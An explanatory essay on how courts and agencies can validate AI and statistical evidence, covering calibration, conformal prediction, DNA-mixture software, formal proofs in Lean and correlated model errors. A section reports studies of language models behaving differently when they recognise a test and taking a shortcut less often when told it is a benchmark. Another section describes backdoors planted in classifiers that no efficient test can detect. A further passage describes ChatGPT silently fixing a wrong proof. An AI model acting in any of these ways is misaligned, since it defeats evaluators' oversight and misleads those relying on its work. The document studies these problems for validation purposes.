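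Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. For many of the algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database, with results published in December 2025. At a lower match threshold, the rate of false matches was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women.

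### Calibrated scores

A score of 0.9 from the cargo classifier means a 90 percent chance only if the classifier is *calibrated*. Testers check this by sorting past cases into bands by score and counting the outcomes in each band.

A calibrated score can be uninformative. If 1 percent of shipments are weapons-related, a model that gives every shipment a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish weapons shipments from others. Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes. If the cargo classifier is calibrated on test data in which half the shipments are weapons-related, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In use, where the starting odds are 1 to 99 rather than 1 to 1, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 percent.

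### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a set of answers that has a stated chance of including the right one. For example, an analyst might start with 99 past shipments whose right answers are known. For each shipment, the analyst calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A larger number means a worse miss. The analyst then sorts the 99 numbers and uses the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new shipment, the analyst does the same calculation for each possible answer and keeps every answer whose number is no higher than the cut-off.

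If the new shipment comes from the same source as the other 99, its number for the right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the numbers are ranked from lowest to highest. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the right answer with a probability of at least 90 percent, however poor the classifier is. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the past number whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), with the rank rounded up.

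With a cut-off of 0.7, the set includes every answer to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If a shipment has a probability of 0.9 for "weapons", the set contains only that answer. If the probability is 0.6, the set contains both "weapons" and "innocent", and the analyst can see that the classifier cannot settle the case.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all cases. If nine in ten benefits claimants are nationals, the sets could include the right answer for 98 percent of nationals and only 18 percent of foreigners and still average 90 percent. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to shipments whose sets contain only one answer. More than 10 percent of those answers may be wrong, because sets that contain both possible answers always include the right one and raise the average.

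An agency can set a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough past cases from each. Mathematicians have proved that extending the guarantee to every individual's exact circumstances requires either further assumptions about the data or sets too large to be useful.

### What DNA-mixture software computes

Courts have argued longest about validation in cases involving *probabilistic genotyping*, software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. The fullest account of the dispute is in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Programmers wrote this software line by line, so it is not a learned model in the sense used here, but as with a learned model, nobody can check its answers by eye.

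At each location that laboratories test, a person has two variants, one from each parent. In a small or mixed sample, a variant may fail to show up (*drop-out*), or one may appear that comes from contamination (*drop-in*). The software allows for both and calculates a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(test result if the suspect contributed) / P(test result if an unrelated person contributed).

Suppose a DNA sample from one person shows only variant A at some location, and the suspect has A and B. If the suspect left the DNA, B must have dropped out. If each variant has a 10 percent chance of dropping out, the probability of seeing A alone is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose 1 percent of the population have two copies of A, which always show up, and 18 percent have A and another variant. The probability of getting this result from an unrelated person is then 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.09, or about 0.026. The result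 is therefore about 3.4 times as probable if the suspect left the DNA as if an unrelated person did. If the drop-out chance is 1 percent, this ratio falls to about 0.84, which slightly favours the suspect.

The software multiplies the ratios for many locations. Twenty locations like this one would give a combined ratio of about 50 billion with the first drop-out chance and 0.03 with the second. Real programs estimate drop-out from the data, and locations differ, so the difference would rarely be this large. Still, validation has to test the assumptions about drop-out as well as the arithmetic.

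A likelihood ratio is the number by which the DNA evidence multiplies the odds that the suspect contributed, not the odds themselves. If 10 million other people could equally well have left the DNA, the starting odds are 1 to 10 million, and a ratio of a million raises them only to 1 to 10. The court's opinion in *Pickett* obscures this difference by describing the ratio as a comparison of the probabilities that each person was the contributor.

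Some published error rates are calculated from the same probability model as the likelihood ratios they accompany. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* reports a likelihood ratio of 16.4 trillion with an error rate of one in 1.42 quadrillion. That rate can be calculated, but counting errors could not establish it, because that would take more than 4 quadrillion tests without an error. By definition, any result with a ratio of at least *x* is at most 1/*x* times as probable for a non-contributor as for a contributor, so the probability that a non-contributor gets such a ratio is at most 1/*x*. This bound holds only if the model's probabilities are right, and it leaves out swapped samples, contamination and programming errors.

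### Who ran the studies

Police arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Analysts using ordinary methods identified him as the main source of DNA on a ski mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked him to a revolver.

The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for the prosecution and cited more than thirty validation studies and publications. The court observed that he had not mentioned that he and current or former employees were involved in those studies. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advised the White House, had called for independent evaluation of whether the methods are scientifically valid and whether the software carries them out correctly. According to the court, nobody had done the second evaluation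 for TrueAllele.

Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Perlin replied that it ran to about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it. The company offered a supervised inspection, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million fine for breaching confidentiality. New Jersey's attorney general argued that the law did not require infallible software, and that the studies, Perlin's testimony and acceptance by other courts were enough.

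The court sided with Pickett, holding that a defendant who shows a specific need is entitled to the source code and to records of testing, design, bugs and changes, under an order that protects the company's secrets. The court relied partly on what experts had found in similar programs, including the one that New York City's medical examiner abandoned. Upturn, a technology-policy group that filed a brief, reported that the New York code did not implement the methods its validation studies had used, so the measured error rate applied to a different calculation. Upturn also pointed out that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

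Developers disputed parts of this account. STRmix (2021), a reply from the makers of a rival program, argued that some of the briefs had misdescribed that program. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information.

The ruling's reach is limited because it concerned a hearing under the *Frye* test, which depends on whether the relevant scientific field accepts a method. New Jersey's Supreme Court relied on that test until 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026). In the case with the 16.4 trillion ratio, the defence objected that it needed the source code and that there was no known error rate for the data, but the judge admitted TrueAllele's results in December 2024.

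The reasoning in *Pickett* is sound for any software. Reading the code can reveal a bug that few test cases trigger, and testing can expose a bad assumption in code that runs as intended. For a learned model, the defence would also need the weights and the test cases, because the code does not contain the decision rule.

### Cases outside the tested range

PCAST considered the program STRmix validated for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest contributed at least 20 percent of the DNA. Grits for Breakfast's *Digesting new Daubert opinion on DNA* (2019) describes how federal judge Janet Neff treated these figures as firm limits and excluded a result because the person's share was much smaller. An appeals court reversed her decision in 2021.

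Judges still disagree about such boundaries. A Minnesota court excluded testimony about a five-person mixture because the laboratory's interpretation went beyond its own validation, according to Forensic Resources' *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)*. A New York judge refused to hold a hearing on STRmix results for a mixture of possibly five or more people. The Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) declined to exclude STRmix results, and its order named the two versions used.

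The stricter judges have the better statistical argument, because three hundred tests without an error on three-person DNA mixtures put no upper limit on the error rate for five-person mixtures. But no real case matches the test samples exactly, so a court has to decide which differences matter, and that requires some knowledge of how the method works.

A laboratory may not know that a sample is outside the tested range. In *United States v. Ortiz*, an analyst judged that a sample contained DNA from five people. A defence expert showed good reason to believe there were six or more. Nobody had validated STRmix for that many contributors, and the court excluded the result. Criminal Legal News cites a study in which analysts got the number wrong every time there were six or more contributors.

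### Which average applies to one claim

A single case belongs to many groups, each with its own error rate. Suppose the benefits agency tests its faulty network on 10,000 claims, of which 500 come from foreigners and 500 have totals above 10. The network's only mistake is to wrongly flag 100 claims from foreigners whose totals are just under the limit. The contested claim comes from a foreigner with a total of 12.

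| Comparison group | Claims | Errors | Error rate | Includes the contested claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | Yes |
| Claims the network flagged | 600 | 100 | 17% | Yes |
| Claims by foreigners | 500 | 100 | 20% | Yes |
| Foreigners with totals above 9 and no higher than 10 | 100 | 100 | 100% | No |
| Claims with totals above 10 | 500 | 0 | 0% | Yes |

The agency and the claimant could truthfully give a court different error rates, 1 percent and 20 percent. The last row is the right one for this claim, but the reviewer knows that only because the written procedure shows that the total is what matters. With a model that predicts fraud, nobody knows in advance which facts separate the reliable cases from the unreliable ones. Narrowing the group also leaves fewer tests. If only 30 of the test claims resemble the contested one and the model got them all right, the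 upper limit on its error rate is still about 10 percent.

Time weakens the figures too, as smugglers change their routes, claimants' circumstances shift and the agency retrains its network.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models pose a further problem because they may behave differently when their input looks like a test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on this in December 2026. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

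Recognising a test does not necessarily change the result. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal values linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way the behaviour changed, or by how much.

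Other experiments have found changes in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the setting as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and used a single artificial setting, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

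Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose can therefore look less safe than it is.

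A reviewer can't correct a measured error rate for this effect without knowing its direction. A better approach is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary work. The benefits agency could add closed claims with known answers to its daily queue, in the usual format and with their original documents, and compare the results with those from its formal study.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient test finds

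A dishonest supplier could also build a model to pass the validation test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control the classifier's answer, and sells applicants a small change to their applications that guarantees approval. The bank's test on held-out applications shows the promised accuracy because ordinary applications almost never contain the change.

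Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier from testers who can only submit queries. Without the secret key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most online security does.

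The second result applies to testers who have the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. The supplier follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. No efficient test can then tell the altered network from one trained without tampering, even if the supplier reveals those numbers. This assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are hard to solve, which nobody has proved. The result does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

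The theorems concern what efficient tests can achieve in general. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network whose answer on any input can be reversed by a small change to that input can look exactly like a robust network, so no verifier can be fast in every case. A complete verifier might still determine whether a small network is robust.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later narrowed the threat for cases where an attacker can plant a hidden trigger only through the labels on training examples. The model learns the trigger from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it the same way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. But a reviewer seldom has examples of the trigger, and the proof does not apply to an attacker who controls the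 random numbers or writes the weights directly.

A buyer can reduce the risk before any decision is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier give a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training method with random numbers the buyer provided. This works if the buyer can specify the method, but not if the buyer hired the supplier for its expertise in choosing one. The backdoor may remain even if the buyer trains the model further. Adding random noise to each input can disable the backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret change to the input that triggers it is. Too much noise would spoil the model's ordinary answers.

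## Checking the answer without relying on the model

A backdoor that no efficient test can find would matter much less if every answer came with evidence that it was right. Some answers do come with such evidence, called a certificate. For example, if a program reports that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two factors, whether the program found them by a clever method, by luck or under the control of a dishonest supplier.

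### A refutation that nobody had to take on trust

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is about 3-SAT, the true-or-false puzzle also used to show why verifying a network can be slow. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* variables. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

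On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had produced. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, for *n* variables and *m* conditions, as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of". As *n* grows, log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* however small *c* is. That contradicts the hypothesis.

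The refutation came with a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each step in a Lean proof applies an axiom, a definition or a theorem already proved, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step is valid. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel examines only the finished file, so nobody needed to know how the AI had found the proof or how many attempts it had taken.

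People wanted to understand the theorem. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI describes its own manuscripts as a form of raw research data in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The simpler proofs help explain why the hypothesis is false, but they do not show how the AI reached that result.

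### What the statement says

Lean can check the proof of a statement, but not whether the statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is 3 or more. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

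This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, so people soon notice the error. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. If the formal definition of running time let a machine look up an answer of any length in one step, the kernel would accept a proof that 3-SAT is easy, even though the proof would have no bearing on the hypothesis.

Someone therefore had to read the definitions. Szeider read them within a day and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The formal version has (log log *n*)² where the paper has log log *n*, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. The certificate therefore does not cover the paper's sharper bound, nor does it show that the algorithm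 would make useful software. Szeider calculated that on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store, the algorithm merely tries every possibility.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The Xena blog describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. An earlier release of OpenAI's mathematics included 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

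Writing the proof can be laborious too. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short calculation that obviously runs quickly. Specialists would not bother to argue this on paper, yet proving it formally is very complicated.

### When the other side writes the proof

The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called *comparator*. The reviewer writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank. The other party supplies the proof. The tool then checks that the statement and all its definitions are unchanged, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it.

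A court could use this division of labour by having the judge or a neutral expert settle the statement before either party offers a proof. According to the Lean manual, the court would still have to assume that Lean's logic is sound, the tool is secure, no bug is shared by every kernel, and the trusted statement is free of human error. Lean's own kernel has had at least one bug that affected soundness, according to Xena. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the bigger worry is that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one intended.

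Checking a certificate can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Xena reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean checks only the code, not the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the valid Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been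 misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. They claim only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that it is wrong. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to check individual steps of written proofs, also accepts a successful check only if the formal statement matches the original claim. A court that received a certified conclusion with a page of reasons would have to assess the reasons separately.

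### Models that prove each answer

Most models produce an answer and no proof. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training models to supply both in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their *self-proving model* gives an answer *y* to an input *x*, then answers questions from a verifier, a fixed program that accepts or rejects. There are three conditions:

- Completeness: for every input, some prover can get the verifier to accept the right answer.
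- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get the verifier to accept with a probability above a small number *s*.
- Self-proving: when inputs come from a stated distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier with a probability of at least β.

β is an average, so if it is 0.6, the model fails to prove its answer in up to 40 percent of cases, and the reviewer has to settle those another way. But soundness applies to every input, including unusual ones and ones an opponent chose. If *s* is one half, repeating the questioning 40 times independently reduces the chance that a wrong answer passes to less than one in a trillion. An error rate measured on past cases does not limit the chance of a wrong answer in the case in dispute.

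The experiments used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18 it is 6. The model proves this by supplying two more numbers, −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18 and that

(−1) × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6.

Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the left side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A false answer of 3 would fail the check, because every sum of multiples of 48 and 18 is a multiple of 6. Here *s* is zero.

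A small transformer with about 6 million weights learned to give the right divisor almost every time for numbers up to 10,000, but it had more trouble proving its answers. After it was trained on records of successful proofs, the verifier accepted its proofs in about 60 percent of cases. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78 percent, and records that included the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it to 96 percent. The experiments show that the training works on a toy problem, with a certificate that mathematicians have known for centuries, but not how well it will work on harder problems.

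The main obstacle is the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, points out that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers, and studies trained ones instead. Trained verifiers can handle a wider range of tasks, but they can make mistakes that a prover learns to exploit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person as the verifier. It acknowledges that guarantees in earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds of questioning, conditions that would be hard for a tired caseworker to meet.

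The benefits agency could quickly write a verifier for its formula, since the verifier only has to redo the sum, but DWP could not write one for fraud.

### Putting a statute into logic

Legal rules with definite conditions are closer to mathematics. Suppose a statute says: "A person qualifies for the supplement if they live alone or care for a child, unless their savings exceed 10,000 euros." Write A for living alone, C for caring for a child, S for savings above the limit and Q for qualifying. One translation is

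Q = (A or C) and not S.

To test whether a claimant qualifies, the reviewer gives a program called a *solver* the rule, the facts and the statement that the claimant does not qualify. If these cannot all be true, the rule and the facts imply that the claimant qualifies. If they can, the solver returns an example in which the rule and the facts hold but the claimant does not qualify. Many solvers can also write a proof for a separate program to check. This is the same kind of problem as 3-SAT, but those from a contract or a benefits rule are usually small.

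Now take a claimant who lives alone and has savings of 12,000 euros. Under this translation they do not qualify. But someone might read "unless" as applying only to people who care for a child:

Q = A or (C and not S).

Then the claimant does qualify. The solver is right both times, and the dispute is about what the statute means.

In tax law, too, the hard part is translating the rules and facts into logic. In 2020, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published a set of test cases on parts of the US tax code, along with a handwritten logic program that solves all of them. Once people had translated the rules and facts correctly, the deduction was routine. The developers of Catala, a programming language for legislation, found a bug in the official implementation of France's family benefits while translating the rules.

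Language models can now do much of the translating. In November 2025, researchers at Amazon Web Services described a system that turns an organisation's written policies into logic and checks statements against them. They reported soundness above 99 percent, meaning the system almost never passed a statement that the policy did not support. For important answers, it translates the statement several times and has a solver check whether the versions are equivalent. With the supplement rule, this comparison would find the claimant who lives alone with savings of 12,000 euros, and a lawyer could decide which reading is right. It would miss a misreading common to every version. The 99 percent figure also does not measure how many valid statements the system failed to pass. And a court cannot rewrite an unclear statute as easily as an organisation can rewrite an unclear policy.

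Contracts are harder for models to read than that figure might suggest. Sadhu and colleagues tested six models on confidentiality agreements and measured accuracies of 57.7 to 76.7 percent, where guessing would score 50. Those models answered without a solver, but a model that misreads a clause in English is likely to mistranslate it into logic too. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used solvers on similar agreements to test whether a model's stated reasons entail its answer. A model can pass that test even if its reasons misdescribe the contract.

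### Words that logic cannot settle

Some terms, including "reasonable" in nearly all its uses, have no complete definition to translate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of law. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover roller skates.

Suppose the agency may withdraw the supplement only after "reasonable notice". A translator can treat "the notice was reasonable" as a single fact, R, and let a person decide whether it is true. The solver can then prove that the withdrawal was lawful if R is true. This is still useful because it shows the judge what they still have to decide. If the translator defines R as "at least 14 days' notice", the proof looks complete, but the translator has made the judge's decision. A claimant who was in hospital for those 14 days would have good reason to object.

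Facts come from outside the logic as well, so a solver cannot detect a false one.

### Quotations and citations

A citation lets a reader check part of a model's answer without relying on the model. Finding the right precedent among millions of judgments may take a lawyer days, but checking that a cited case exists takes a minute. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the case names would have shown that the cases did not exist.

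The accuracy of an automated citation check depends on the database it uses. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ovcharov whose title summarizes this problem, *Citation grounding measures the oracle*. If a database holds 90 percent of real cases and a model cites 1,000 cases, all real and typical of real cases overall, the checker will wrongly report about 100 of them as invented, so a reviewer should treat "not found" as a reason to look further.

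Checking a quotation word for word is mechanical, but it proves only that the words appear in the source. The words "an official may reduce the award" could come from a sentence that begins "In no case does this section mean that". Someone has to read the passage, decide whether it supports the point, and find out whether a later court overruled it. Proving that no contrary precedent exists is harder because it requires searching all the other case law. None of these checks shows that the citation influenced the answer, which requires an experiment on the model.

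### What an analyst can settle

An intelligence judgment usually mixes claims that records can settle with claims that they cannot. Suppose the model's report on the filament-winding machine now reads: "The ship was in port on 3 May. The buyer shares an address with a former supplier to the missile programme. The buyer intends the machine for missiles, and the programme will test a new motor within two years."

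An analyst can check the first sentence against port records and satellite images, and the second against a company register. These checks don't depend on the model, but the records themselves can be false. A ship can broadcast a false position and a company can file a false address, so two records of different kinds are better than one. A genuine document proves only that somebody wrote it, so an analyst who confirms that an intercepted letter is genuine can still doubt its claim that the machine is for gas cylinders.

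There is no such record of a buyer's intent. Orders, payments and the hiring of missile engineers can make a particular intent more or less likely, but the buyer might be undecided, or might lie in a private letter. Nobody can check the forecast until the two years are up. Before then, the analyst can examine the reasons for it and the forecaster's past accuracy, though past accuracy is evidence about forecasts in general.

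Splitting a report this way prevents a common mistake. An analyst who confirms the ship, the date and the address may then trust the sentence about intent, even though none of those checks tested it.

### When two models agree

It is tempting to corroborate a model with another model. Whether that helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

When 1 shipment in 100 is weapons-related, only about 15 percent of the cargo classifier's flags are right. The table shows what happens when a second model also flags the shipment.

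| How the second model behaves on shipments the first has flagged | Chance that the shipment is weapons-related |
|---|---|
| Independent: flags 90% of weapons shipments and 5% of innocent ones | 77% |
| Similar: flags 95% of weapons shipments and 80% of innocent ones | 18% |
| Identical: flags all of them | 15% |

In the middle row, the second model may be as accurate as the first when tested alone. It adds little because it wrongly flags the same innocent shipments, perhaps because both models were trained on the same archive of past seizures.

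Language models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Intelligence agencies call a similar problem *circular reporting*, in which two reports seem to confirm each other but come from one source.

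An informant who has never seen the cargo records is better corroboration than a second classifier, even if the informant is less accurate. A reviewer who wants to use a second model should ask what data each model learned from and how often both got the same case wrong in tests on cases with known answers.

### Where checking is easier than answering

These examples differ mainly in how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one.

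| Question | Is checking easier? | What a person must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | Much easier, once there is a formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Does this case exist, and does it contain these words? | Much easier | Whether it supports the point and is still good law |
| Was the ship in port on 3 May? | Easier, if independent records exist | Whether the records are genuine |
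| Does this conclusion follow from the contract? | Easier, after translation | The translation and any open-textured terms |
| Does the claim's total exceed 10? | About the same, since both take one sum | Whether the figures are right |
| Is there no precedent to the contrary? | Hardly | Whether the search missed anything |
| Is this claim fraudulent? | Hardly, since checking means investigating | What the claimant knew and intended |
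| Was the notice reasonable? | No | The whole question |
| Will the programme test a motor within two years? | Not until the time is up | How much weight to give the forecast now |

Before buying a model, an institution can require answers that its staff can check themselves. For example, an agency could ask for "the three transactions that contradict the declared income" instead of a fraud score, because a caseworker can look up the transactions. The caseworker would still have to decide whether they amount to fraud, and no one would check the claims that the model didn't flag.

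### A right answer reached by forbidden means

The law often governs how an official reaches a decision as well as what the official decides, whereas a theorem is true however somebody found it.

Suppose the benefits agency runs its check only on foreigners. Every claimant it flags has a total above 10, and each can confirm the sum. All the flags are correct, but nationals with the same totals keep their money. The US Supreme Court faced a similar case in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused it to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted it to nearly everyone else. Yick Wo had broken the ordinance, yet the Court ordered his release because of how officials had applied it. Certificates for individual flags cannot reveal this kind of discrimination, so a reviewer would need to know which claims the agency never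 checked.

Reasons can matter even in a single case. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an American court may uphold a federal agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on. If an official refused a claim because of a rule that did not apply, government lawyers generally cannot save the decision by showing that another rule would have justified it. A solver's proof that the refusal follows from the statute would be the same kind of after-the-fact justification.

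Courts do not always insist on this. In England and Wales, a court reviewing an official decision must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. Proof that the total was 12 could therefore defeat a challenge to the flag there, even if the network had used nationality. Judges can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest.

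The objection is therefore strongest where a legal rule protects something other than accuracy, such as equal treatment or privacy. Recalculating the total resolves a complaint only about whether the agency got it right. A claimant who says the agency considered nationality needs evidence about the network or the agency's procedures, even if the total is correct.
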